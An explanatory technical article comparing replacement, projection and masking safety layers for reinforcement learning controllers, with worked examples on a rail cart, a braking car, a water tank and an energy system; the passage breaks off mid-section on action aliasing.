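# Comparing action masking, projection and replacement as safety layers for reinforcement learning

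## What a safety layer does and what a comparison measures

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of a system (for a small drone, its position, speed and tilt), chooses an action (how hard to drive the rotors) and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. During training the agent has to try actions whose effects it cannot yet predict, and on a physical machine some of those actions cause damage.

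A safety layer checks an agent's actions and, if necessary, changes or restricts them before the machine executes them. Replacement swaps an action that fails the check for one that passes. Projection executes the passing action closest to the agent's proposal. Masking acts earlier and limits the agent's choice to passing actions. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues sorted 47 published works into these three classes and compared the classes on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. Later papers such as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use the same classification and share its main assumption, that some procedure can judge whether an action is safe in a given state.

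### From safe states to verified actions

The set of safe states contains every state that meets the safety specification. For a drone, these might be all positions inside a test cage with the tilt below some limit. The verifier is a safety function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if it has proved action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The verified safe action set of a state contains every action for which φ returns 1.

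For example, a cart on a rail is at position x. An action a between -1 and 1 moves it by that distance, and wind pushes it by some w between -0.1 and 0.1, so its next position is x + a + w. The safe positions are those from -0.5 to 0.5. An action is verified if the next position is safe even under the worst wind, which requires x + a + 0.1 ≤ 0.5 and x + a - 0.1 ≥ -0.5. At x = 0, the verified set is therefore [-0.4, 0.4]. At x = 0.5, the right-hand end of the safe range, it is [-0.9, -0.1], which excludes standing still.

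The verifier may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Verifiers often reject safe actions because they usually compute a set somewhat larger than the set of states the system can reach. For example, if the wind on the rail never exceeds 0.05, then 0.45 is a safe action at x = 0, but the verifier still rejects it.

A check that looks only at the next state is not enough in general. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. Control engineers therefore use control invariant sets. A set of states is control invariant if, from each state in it, some action keeps the system inside. It is robust control invariant if, from each state in it, a single action does so for every allowed disturbance. In the definition in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the controller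 must choose that action before the disturbance arrives. On the rail, the interval from -0.5 to 0.5 is robust control invariant, since the action a = -x always brings the cart to within 0.1 of the centre. The rule a = -x can also serve as a failsafe controller, a backup that keeps the system safe when the agent's own action fails the check.

*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) treats the size of the invariant set as the main measure of how conservative a safety layer is. It adds that the largest such set is very hard to obtain, because finding it means solving a partial differential equation over the whole state space. Engineers working on real systems therefore use a smaller set that they can compute, and the safety layer rules out every state outside it, including safe ones.

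Krasowski and colleagues computed a robust control invariant set for their benchmark in advance and stored it as {s | Cs ≤ q}, a region bounded by flat walls, with one row of the matrix C per wall. At each step they compute the set of states that an action can lead to, represented by a centre c and a matrix G whose columns give the directions and distances that the disturbance can stretch the set. The action passes if Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q, where 1 is a column of ones. The term Cc measures how far the centre lies towards each wall, and |CG|1 is the most that the disturbance can add. On the rail, with c = x + a and a single stretch of 0.1, this test reduces to the two inequalities for the cart. Other verifiers predict several steps ahead and accept an action if it can be followed by a plan that ends in a safe terminal set.

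The proof that the system stays safe is by induction. Suppose the starting state has at least one verified action and the layer executes one. By the definition of the safety function, every possible next state is safe and has a verified action of its own, so the same argument applies at each step until the episode ends. The last state only has to be safe, since no action follows it.

This argument doesn't depend on how the layer arrives at its verified action, so replacement, projection and masking get the same guarantee from the same safety function. A comparison among them therefore has to measure something other than safety. But the argument does require that every executed action pass the check and that the model cover everything the real system can do. Some safety layers don't meet the first condition. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a study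 of drone flight, defines the safety function in the same way but allows the substitute action to be either provably safe or "simply a well behaved one". If the substitute is only well behaved, the induction stops at the first step where the layer uses it.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard assurance

Much work called safe reinforcement learning offers no proof of this kind. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of assurance, and comparing methods at different levels causes much confusion.

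Soft constraints encourage safety. The designer may deduct reward for unsafe behaviour, or may put a limit on a measured cost. The latter is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward subject to

E[sum of costs over an episode] ≤ d

where E is the average over many episodes and d is the limit. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, an episode lasts 100 steps and d = 1. A policy that makes one unsafe step in every episode meets the limit. So does a policy that behaves perfectly in 99 episodes and spends the whole of the hundredth in an unsafe state. The average does not distinguish them, though an engineer certainly would.

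*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, uses an inequality to show what a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps implies. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.05 per episode would keep at least 95% of episodes free of violations. However, it is hard to know whether the trained policy meets the limit. In the survey's table of algorithms, the best-known methods that use such limits, including constrained policy optimization and the Lagrangian variants of standard algorithms, have no theoretical guarantee of safety. Several others have one only after convergence, so it does not cover training.

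Probabilistic guarantees bound the chance of a violation. In the formulation of Brunke and colleagues, each constraint must hold with probability at least p at each step. With p = 0.99 and 100 independent steps, only about 37% of episodes would have no violation. Wachi and colleagues also describe a stricter version, the joint chance constraint, which bounds the probability of a violation anywhere in the episode. Methods at this level suit systems whose errors an engineer can describe statistically but cannot give a fixed bound.

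A hard guarantee rules out violations at every step and for every disturbance that the model allows. Provably safe reinforcement learning means a hard guarantee during both training and use, which the induction above supplies. A hard guarantee needs a model that covers all of the system's real behaviour, whereas a soft constraint needs no model because the agent learns about danger by encountering it. In practice, a hard guarantee often also needs a modest safety specification. Krasowski and colleagues note that for cars and robots operating among people, designers commonly count only the collisions that the machine itself causes.

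Authors sometimes classify the same method differently. SafeLayer, a 2018 method by Gal Dalal and colleagues, corrects actions using a learned model of the constraints. Wachi and colleagues list it as safe both in training and after convergence, while Krasowski and colleagues list it among the probabilistic methods, which sometimes allow unsafe actions. The two descriptions are compatible if the guarantee holds only when the learned model is accurate, so a label such as "safe during training" is of little use without its assumptions.

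### One proposal, three layers

Put the cart back at the middle of the rail, where the verified set is [-0.4, 0.4], and let the agent propose 0.8.

Replacement rejects the proposal and executes something else. With the failsafe controller a = -x that something is 0. The other common choice is a random draw, uniform over the verified set, which might turn out to be 0.1 or -0.25. Neither depends on the 0.8, so an agent that wanted to go right may find itself going left. Projection executes 0.4, the nearest verified action. Masking, in the form that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions, squeezes the full range of actions into the verified one:

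new action = (a - min A) × (width of verified set / width of A) + min of verified set

Here A is the full range, from -1 to 1. For a = 0.8 this gives 1.8 × 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.32.

If the agent now proposes 0.3, which is safe, replacement and projection leave it unchanged. The rescaling mask turns it into 0.12 because it shrinks the whole action range to fit the safe range. The advantage of rescaling is that each verified action corresponds to exactly one proposal. Projection turns every proposal from 0.4 to 1 into 0.4, an effect known as action aliasing.

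Masks that rescale actions alter proposals that were already safe, but other masks do not. With a finite list of actions, the usual mask sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the other probabilities. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends this to continuous actions by cutting off the policy's distribution at the edge of the permitted set. Two further masks in the paper handle sets with more complicated shapes, and both reduce to the rescaling formula on an interval.

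Examining single proposals is not enough, because most policies for continuous control sample their actions at random during training. Suppose the policy at x = 0 is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The upper edge of the verified set, 0.4, is 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, so 57.9% of proposals exceed it. The lower edge, -0.4, is 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so 3.6% fall below it. In total, 61.5% of proposals are unsafe.

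Projection moves about 58% of the probability to exactly 0.4 and another 3.6% to exactly -0.4, and leaves the remaining 38.5% unchanged. The agent therefore tries the same action more than half the time and sees little of the interior of the safe set.

Replacement by uniform sampling leaves safe proposals unchanged and spreads the 61.5% probability of an unsafe proposal evenly over the verified set, including actions on the far left that this policy would hardly ever choose. Krasowski and colleagues remark that this favours exploration over exploitation. Replacement by the failsafe controller puts all 61.5% on 0 instead.

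Rescaling turns the policy into a Gaussian with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, the same shape on a smaller scale. About 16% of the original policy's draws lie outside [-1, 1], and a program that clips them to that range before rescaling will send nearly all of them to 0.4. This clipping would happen even without a safety layer.

The average executed action is about 0.25 under projection, 0.2 under rescaling (a little less with clipping) and 0.04 under either kind of replacement. If the task rewards movement to the right, this particular policy does best under projection and worst under replacement. This does not show that projection is the better layer, because the policy will change as it learns. An agent that gains little from unsafe proposals has a strong incentive to stop making them.

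### What the agent learns from a changed action

The agent learns from records of state, action, next state and reward, called learning tuples. When a safety layer changes the action, the designer must choose which action and reward to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. All four record the next state that actually followed and start from the reward that the executed action earned.

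Suppose the cart's reward is the distance it is commanded to move right, and the designer sets the penalty at half the size of the correction. The agent proposes 0.8 and projection executes 0.4.

| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Intervention penalty | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safe action | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8, and separately 0.4 | 0.2, and separately 0.4 |

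The naive tuple records the agent's own proposal, which makes the safety layer part of the agent's environment. If the agent proposes 0.8, the tuple pairs 0.8 with the outcome that followed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement with one that builds the projection into the policy itself, a choice that matters a good deal for projection. The weakness of the naive tuple is that a proposal of 0.5 also gets a recorded reward of 0.4, so the agent has no signal that 0.5 was closer to the safe action.

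With the intervention penalty (Krasowski and colleagues call it the "adaption penalty"), a proposal of 0.5 earns 0.35 and a proposal of 0.8 earns 0.2, so the reward now rises as proposals get closer to the safe set. A constant penalty is simpler, but the agent learns from it only that it has left the set, not by how much. Either kind changes what the agent maximises, and a badly chosen penalty can teach it to avoid the layer at the expense of the task.

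The safe action tuple accurately records what the machine did, but the policy did not choose the recorded action. Off-policy algorithms can still learn from it because they accept actions of any origin. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the data come from the current policy, and a substitute action breaks that assumption. The tuple also omits the proposed 0.8, so the agent gets no direct evidence about that proposal. The option called "both" stores the penalised proposal and the executed action as two records whenever the layer intervenes.

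Masking leaves fewer choices about which tuple to train on. With a finite list of actions, the agent can only pick verified ones, so the naive and safe action tuples are the same. When masking works by rescaling, it changes practically every action, and Krasowski and colleagues argue that recording the changed action would make learning inconsistent. They train masked agents on the naive tuple alone.

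### What to measure, and when

Comparisons of safety layers use four measures. Reward is the score on the task itself. If an agent trains with a penalty, a fair comparison leaves the penalty out of the reported reward, as Krasowski and colleagues do in their training curves. Otherwise the agent would look worse simply because its designer chose to train it with a penalty.

Violations are the steps or episodes in which the system leaves the safe states. A verified layer should have none, so any violation points to a bug, a numerical error or a wrong model. The count is mainly useful when the comparison includes agents that have not been proved safe.

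The intervention rate is the share of steps in which the layer changed the agent's action. For the Gaussian policy at x = 0, it is 61.5% under both replacement and projection. Any gap between the two layers' rates in an experiment therefore comes from what the agents have learned and where they are on the rail. The rate also ignores the size of each change, so a correction from 0.41 to 0.4 counts as much as one from 1 to 0.4.

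For a rescaling mask, the share of changed steps would be close to 100% whatever the agent did, so it would be uninformative. Krasowski and colleagues instead use the average volume of the verified action set over an episode, divided by its volume at the system's resting point. This is a sensible measure, but a high value means that the verified set is large and the mask is loose, whereas a high share of changed steps under replacement means constant interference. A ranking that compares masking with projection and replacement on "intervention rate" therefore deserves little weight.

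Computing time is the time that the verifier and the correction add to each control step. If they finish after the next action is due, the safety guarantee is of no use. Some verifiers do part of their computation before training starts, and a careful comparison reports that time separately from the time added to each step.

Each measure can be taken during training or deployment, and the two results can conflict. During training the policy is still changing and acts partly at random, and reward figures show how fast the agent learns and how much reward it loses while learning. In deployment the policy is fixed. Krasowski and colleagues report both, with training curves over ten random starting points for each learning algorithm and tables from 30 episodes with the trained agents. On the pendulum, most of the trained agents rarely or never triggered the layer, so the deployment figures show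 much smaller differences between the designs than the training curves do.

An agent with no violations in deployment may have crashed many times during training, which does not matter in a simulator but matters greatly on a real drone. A training run without violations under a safety layer does not show that the policy is safe by itself, and the safety proof no longer applies if someone removes the layer after training. Zero violations in 30 independent episodes is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of nearly one episode in ten. This hardly matters for an agent behind a verified layer, because the assurance of safety comes from the proof and the episodes only test the implementation. For a constrained learner, which has no such proof, 30 episodes without violations are weak evidence of safety.

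## Replacing unsafe actions

Replacement acts after the agent has chosen. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a, and the verifier computes φ(s, a). If the result is 1, the layer passes a to the machine unchanged. If it is 0, the layer discards a and calls a replacement function ψ, which returns some action from the verified set. The machine executes that action and moves to its next state, and the agent receives a learning tuple. As a formula:

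executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

A programmer can implement replacement outside the agent by wrapping the simulator or machine in a function that checks each action. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that see only images. An object detector locates the obstacles in each image, and a monitor derived from a computer-checked proof tests the proposed action against those positions. If the action fails the test, the wrapper replaces it with a safe one chosen at random. The learning algorithm, PPO in their case, needs no changes.

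### Choosing the substitute

Any verified action preserves the safety proof, so the designer can choose ψ on other grounds. The simplest choice to describe is a uniform random draw from the verified set. If the list of actions is finite, the layer can check every one to find that set, but with continuous actions it needs either an explicit description of the set or repeated draws from the full range until an action passes. On the rail, the full range has width 2 and the verified set has width 0.8, so repeated drawing takes 2.5 attempts on average. A machine with six independent inputs, each restricted to the same degree, would need about 244.

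A failsafe controller needs to supply only one safe action, and the effort doesn't grow with the number of actions. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when the verified set takes too long to compute during operation. The controller is difficult to obtain, however. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis computes the safe states and the best evasive action together, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits it to about four in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) presents a less computationally demanding method for robots, which always keeps a safe plan from the previous planning round, such as staying stopped indefinitely. When the agent's new plan is unsafe, the layer first tries to adjust it, and the robot performs the failsafe manoeuvre only if the adjustment fails.

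A fallback action can itself be unsafe. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) describes a projection layer that switches to a fallback policy when the agent's proposed action is too far from the permitted set. The fallback puts the home battery into self-consumption mode. For the car charger, the layer has to repeat its own calculation to find the highest permissible power, because charging at full power could exceed the grid limit and trip the main circuit breaker.

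In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), Shao and colleagues choose the replacement based on the agent's proposed action. Before training, their method computes the states a robot can reach while tracking any of a continuum of trajectories, given a known but uncertain model. When the agent's choice is unsafe, the safety layer samples a fixed number of alternatives near it and executes the closest safe one. If no sample is safe, it executes a failsafe action.

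Suppose the agent on the rail proposes 0.8 and the layer samples 0.55, 0.38, 0.92, 0.21 and 0.67. It executes 0.38, the safe sample closest to the proposal. Projection would have chosen 0.4, and with more samples the result would approach that value. This method needs only a safety check, a distance measure and a failsafe action, but the designer must choose how far from the proposal to sample. If the samples never fall below 0.4, none of them passes, and the layer always uses the failsafe action.

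The distance between actions means little when they are discrete, such as "open" and "close". For this case, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) has the agent submit a ranking of actions. The safety layer, called a shield, executes the highest-ranked action that passes the safety check. If every ranked action fails, the shield picks a safe action from outside the ranking. An agent that estimates the value of each action can rank them by those estimates. If it ranks all of them, the shield executes the safe action with the highest estimate, which is also what a greedy agent would choose behind a mask.

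"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The outflow is at most 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. The agent can only open or close the valve, so every replacement strategy replaces a rejected "open" with "close". The strategies differ only when at least two verified actions remain.

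The shield comes from a calculation that treats the environment as an opponent and finds every state from which the controller can always avoid a violation. This gives the full list of safe actions in each state, so a replacement shield needs no more information than a masking shield. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) obtains a replacement shield by taking a single action from the list.

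Descriptions of these methods do not always match the published algorithms. In the text of their survey, Krasowski and colleagues list Hunt's method as failsafe replacement, although its published algorithm samples uniformly. They also describe Alshiekh's shield as sampling when no ranked action is safe, whereas the basic construction, for a single proposed action, uses an "arbitrary but fixed" substitute. Grouping past results by strategy therefore requires checking the algorithms themselves.

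### The altered decision process

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process: states, actions, a transition function T(s, a, s') that gives the probability of reaching s' after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). Suppose that the agent learns from the naive tuple, which pairs its own proposal with whatever followed. An unsafe proposal then appears to lead wherever the substitute leads. For a finite list of actions and uniform sampling, Hunt and colleagues write the new transition function as

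T'(s, a, s') = T(s, a, s') if a is safe in s

T'(s, a, s') = the average of T(s, ã, s') over all safe actions ã, otherwise

and they change the reward function in the same way. Krasowski and colleagues extend this to other substitutes by introducing a replacement policy π_r(ã | s), the probability that the layer substitutes ã in state s. After an unsafe proposal, the transition probabilities and the expected reward become

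T_r(s, s') = Σ π_r(ã | s) T(s, ã, s')

r_r(s) = Σ π_r(ã | s) r(s, ã)

where both sums run over the verified actions. With continuous actions, integrals replace the sums. Uniform sampling sets π_r to one divided by the volume of the verified set, and a failsafe controller puts all the probability on one action.

The proposal a appears in neither formula, so all unsafe proposals in a given state have the same consequences. On the rail, the verified set at position x runs from -0.4 - x to 0.4 - x. Its midpoint is -x, which is also the failsafe action. If the reward is the distance commanded to the right, the average reward after a rejected proposal is therefore -x under either substitute. However, the cart's next position can be anywhere between -0.5 and 0.5 after a uniform draw, but is within 0.1 of the centre after the failsafe action.

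Replacing unsafe actions changes the process in which the agent maximises reward, so the best policy can change too. In one of Hunt's test tasks, an agent collects messes for reward and should avoid obstacles. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, so the agent can gain reward by colliding with obstacles unless the safety layer replaces those actions.

Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered process earns exactly as much as the best safe policy in the original. A policy that never chooses an unsafe action behaves identically in both processes. Conversely, every policy in the altered process corresponds to a safe policy in the original, obtained by spreading the probability of the unsafe actions evenly over the safe ones. For example, if a policy chooses left, stay and right with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and right is unsafe, the equivalent safe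 policy chooses left with probability 0.45 and stay with 0.55.

Their theorem also states that an algorithm that converges to the best policy in the original process will, with the layer added, converge to the best safe policy. This requires an extra condition, because the layer changes the process, and an algorithm that succeeds on the original may not succeed on the changed one. The algorithm's convergence guarantee must cover every process of the relevant kind, and deep reinforcement learning algorithms generally lack such a guarantee. Since a verifier may also reject safe actions, the agent can at most find the best policy among those the verifier accepts.

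The choice of substitute affects whether the agent learns to stop proposing unsafe actions. With a fixed substitute, as Hunt and colleagues argue, the agent cannot distinguish an unsafe action from the safe one that replaces it. A substitute drawn at random from the safe actions is usually worse on average than the best safe action, so proposing an unsafe action lowers expected reward. This is a stronger reason to prefer the random draw than the one Hunt and colleagues give, which is that its more variable outcomes will probably teach the agent to avoid unsafe proposals. Their explanation is doubtful because variance alone gives an agent that maximises expected reward no reason to avoid an action.

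A failsafe action also reduces reward whenever it is not the best action available. If the cart's task were to stay near the centre, the failsafe action a = -x would be the best action everywhere, and every unsafe proposal would earn as much as the best safe one. The agent would then have no incentive to learn the task, because the safety layer would perform it.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to handle the missing signal for a rejected action. The designer can punish the proposal, or can give it the reward that the substitute earned, which leaves the agent without a signal that the proposal was unsafe. Under the second option, unsafe proposals may well become part of the agent's best policy. Punishment doesn't guarantee that they disappear either, so the shield has to stay in place after training under both options. If the agent ranks several actions, it can also learn from every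 rejected one at once. When all k ranked actions fail, one step yields k + 1 updates, the last for the action that was executed.

The formulas also assume that the agent's state contains everything that determines the verdict. In the water tank, the verdict on "close" depends on how long ago the valve opened, which the agent cannot tell from the water level alone. The shield would therefore sometimes accept and sometimes reject the same proposal at the same level. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the learner can also take the shield's internal state as an input.

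Replacement is a poor fit for algorithms that differentiate the reward through a model of the system to find out how to change the action. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these algorithms need a differentiable map from unsafe actions to safe ones. A failsafe action does not vary with the action the agent proposes, so its derivative with respect to the proposal is zero, and the agent gets no information about how to change it.

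Hunt and colleagues compared uniform replacement with plain PPO on four simulated tasks. During training, plain PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task, while the agents with replacement took none. These figures are medians over at least four runs. The final reward was equal on one task and similar on two. On the fourth, a car-following task, the agent with replacement scored 967 and plain PPO scored 529. The results support replacement in general, but they are not evidence that sampling is better than other ways of choosing a substitute, because the experiment tested only one.

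### Fallback rules and repeated requests in an energy system

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) directly compares two substitutes for unsafe actions, using a simulated site that has to meet its own demand for electricity and heat. The site has a 0.8 megawatt wind turbine, 1 megawatt of solar panels, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, a 2 megawatt-hour battery and a 3.5 megawatt-hour heat store. It can exchange electricity with the grid but has no outside supply of heat, so a bad action can leave users without heating.

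The agent learns with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The layer uses constraint functions, formulas that determine whether an action is permissible in the current state. In a follow-up, Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023) stress that the layer does not require a complete model of the plant, its disturbances or its measurement noise. However, checking only the current action does not complete the induction needed for a hard guarantee.

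Their first method, SafeFallback, replaces a rejected action with the output of a simple rule-based policy, such as one that switches on the energy sources in a fixed order of priority. The agent then learns from the tuples that Krasowski and colleagues call "both".

The second method, GiveSafe, returns each rejected action to the agent with a penalty and asks for another until one passes, rather than using a fallback policy. The penalised tuple records that the system stayed in the same state, because the machine executed nothing. The altered process therefore differs from the one under SafeFallback, where an unsafe proposal leads to the state that the fallback rules produce.

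If the policy stays fixed between requests, GiveSafe samples from the policy's own distribution, restricted to the permissible actions and rescaled, rather than uniformly. For example, a policy that chooses left, stay and right with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would choose left with probability 0.4 and stay with probability 0.6 if right were forbidden. Hunt and colleagues considered drawing from the rescaled policy and warned that it may interfere with training, because the executed action no longer comes from the distribution that the agent learned. GiveSafe also needs randomness in the policy or learning between requests, since a fixed deterministic policy would return the same rejected action forever. If a state has no permissible action, GiveSafe never stops requesting new ones.

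| Method | Score at the start of training |
|---|---|
| SafeFallback | 94.6% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% |
| OptLayer, a projection layer | 77.8% |
| Unprotected agent | 35.5% |

After training, SafeFallback reached 102.9%, compared with 100% for the unprotected agent. Ceusters and colleagues conclude that both their methods are viable and that a good fallback policy helps the agent find better policies.

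Krasowski and colleagues summarise the study as showing that failsafe replacement outperforms sampling. The result is real, but it is weaker evidence about the substitutes than this suggests. SafeFallback starts with an engineer's knowledge of how to run the plant, which GiveSafe lacks. An untrained agent probably proposes many impermissible actions, and the rules take over each time, so much of the 94.6% may reflect how well the rules perform on their own. The agents also learned from different tuples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the substitute from the effect of the training data.

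A cleaner test would hold the tuple fixed and report the fallback policy's score on its own. Krasowski and colleagues came closer to this on their pendulum and quadrotor, where they ran a uniform draw and a failsafe controller with the same tuples. But the failsafe controller works with continuous actions, so when the agent chooses from a finite list, the substitute may not be on that list. The agent cannot learn from a tuple that records such a substitute, so they left these tuples out of the failsafe runs. They still described the importance of the replacement strategy as unclear, especially on more complex tasks.

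## Projecting unsafe actions onto the safe set

A projection layer finds the verified action closest to the agent's proposal by solving an optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ½‖ã - a‖² over ã, subject to s(x, ã) ≤ 0

Here x is the state, a is the proposed action and ã is a candidate for execution. The functions in s encode the verifier, and the layer may execute ã only when all of them are zero or negative. On the rail at x = 0, solving the problem clips a to [-0.4, 0.4].

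Markgraf and colleagues assume that the verified set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each proposed action then has exactly one closest action in the set. Without convexity, a tiny change in the proposed action can cause a large change in the corrected one. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, so that only steering values between -0.3 and 0.3 are unsafe. A proposal of 0.01 becomes 0.3 and a proposal of -0.01 becomes -0.3, which sends the car round the other side. Designers usually avoid this by working with a convex subset, which here means giving up one of the two routes.

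### The quadratic program from a control barrier function

The constraint s often comes from a control barrier function. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list these functions among the recurring tools in ten years of conference sessions on learning and control. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)a, so that the action enters linearly. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate ∇h·f + ∇h·g a, and the designer requires

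∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x) a ≥ -α h(x)

for some positive number α. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every instant, h never drops below h(0)e^(-αt), which is positive, and the system never leaves the safe set.

In any given state, everything in this condition except a is a known number, so the constraint is linear in the action. A quadratic objective with linear constraints is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard solvers handle quickly. With a single constraint, written c·a ≥ b, no solver is necessary:

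executed action = a + c × max(0, b - c·a) / ‖c‖²

The layer shifts the proposal along c just far enough to meet the limit.

For example, a car is d metres from a wall, drives towards it at speed v and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A suitable barrier function is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, h = d - v²/10. It changes at the rate -v - va/5, where a is the acceleration, so the condition becomes

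a ≤ 5(αh/v - 1)

At 25 metres and 10 m/s, h is 15. With α = 1 the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s², and with α = 0.5 it has to brake at 1.25 m/s² or more. When h reaches zero, the limit is -5 m/s², which is full braking, for any α. The choice of α therefore determines how early the layer intervenes. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is not negative, so the program always has a solution inside the safe set.

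The proof assumes that the layer recomputes the limit continuously. If the car accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for a full second, it ends up 13.75 metres from the wall at 12.5 m/s and needs 15.6 metres to stop. A digital controller can add a margin or require h at the next step to be at least (1 - γ) times h now, for some γ between 0 and 1. On the rail, with h = 0.5 - x for the right-hand end, this requirement gives a ≤ γ(0.5 - x) - 0.1 under the worst wind. With γ = 1 this is the limit of the verified set, and with γ = 0.5 it allows only 0.15 at x = 0. The car's next h contains the square of the acceleration, so its discrete-time problem is still convex but no longer a quadratic program.

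### The predictive safety filter

Finding a barrier function for a complicated machine can be difficult. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a safe plan while the machine runs. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, first state the problem for a model that is exactly right:

minimise ‖a - a₀‖ over a₀, a₁, ..., a_(N-1)

subject to x₀ = the current state, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, a_i), every x_i and a_i within its limits, and x_N in a terminal safe set

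The horizon N is the number of steps in the plan. The terminal safe set contains states from which a known controller keeps the system within its limits from then on. Another constraint keeps the plan in the region where the designer trusts the model. Of the actions that can begin a complete plan, a₀ is the one closest to the proposal. The layer executes only a₀, then solves the problem again at the next step.

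Suppose the car chooses its acceleration once per second, and the terminal set consists of states where it is standing still and has not hit the wall. At 25 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the agent proposes 3 m/s². With a horizon of N = 4 steps, the filter executes 1.67 m/s², after which the car could brake at 5, 5 and 1.67 m/s² and stop exactly at the wall. With N = 3, the filter executes 0 because only two braking steps remain after the first, and they can remove at most 10 m/s. A longer horizon makes the filter less conservative but gives the solver more variables.

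When the model is learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger plan with the expected states and tighten the limits so that the true path stays within a growing tube around the plan with a chosen probability. The guarantee covers the entire run but is probabilistic.

### When no safe action exists

The optimisation problem has no solution when its constraints exclude every action, but the machine still needs a command. A disturbance can cause this by pushing the system out of the safe set. If the car is at 9 metres and 10 m/s, then h = -1, and with α = 1 the car must brake at 5.5 m/s² or harder, which is more than the brakes can deliver.

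Constraints can also conflict inside the safe set. On the rail, the left-hand end adds the condition a ≥ 0.1 - γ(0.5 + x). The two conditions leave an interval of width γ - 0.2, so a cautious choice such as γ = 0.1 gives a problem with no solution anywhere on the rail.

A predictive filter can fail to find a plan one step after it found one. The terminal controller of Wabersich and Zeilinger has to keep the system within its limits, but it may let the system leave the terminal set. If it does, the filter cannot extend the old plan by one step, and a new plan of full length may not exist.

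Their algorithm handles this by recording the last time the full problem had a solution. If the full problem later has none, the filter shortens the horizon by the number of steps since then and solves the shorter problem. This problem has a solution because the unexecuted part of the last plan still leads to the terminal set. It still minimises the distance to the agent's proposal, so the filter keeps projecting during the fallback. If the full problem still has no solution after N steps, the terminal controller takes over.

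*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) avoids the separate fallback by requiring an invariant terminal set, which the system never leaves under the terminal controller. The filter can then always extend the old plan by one step, so if a solution exists now, one exists at every later step. However, this places a stricter condition on the terminal set.

*Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) describes a filter that stores a feedback rule that reacts to the measured state, because replaying a fixed list of actions is not enough when there are disturbances. When the agent's input fails the check, the filter applies the rule from the last time the check succeeded, for up to N steps. The system stays within its limits for every allowed disturbance during those steps and is back in the safe set at the end.

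These fallbacks all rely on an earlier valid plan and a correct model. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) addresses systems that start in an infeasible state or reach one through an unexpected disturbance. It uses soft constraints, which the filter may violate for a penalty, to bring the system back to states where the ordinary filter works. The system may violate its limits during recovery, so the safety proof does not cover those steps.

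*FAITH* (2026) replaces the online optimisation with a neural network that outputs a correction to the proposed action. Training penalises the size of the correction and violations of a learned safety condition, with a growing weight on the violations. The network returns an action even if no action meets the condition. However, it only approximates a projection, and learning errors prevent a hard safety guarantee.

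### Action aliasing and its effect on learning

Action aliasing discards information that the learner needs. For example, if a machine has two inputs, u1 and u2, and the constraint u1 ≤ 0.4, the layer executes (0.4, 0.5) when the agent proposes (1.0, 0.5). The proposals (0.7, 0.5) and (0.41, 0.5) lead to the same executed action, and therefore to the same next state and reward.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the executed action responds to small changes in the proposal. Here it is

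diag(0, 1)

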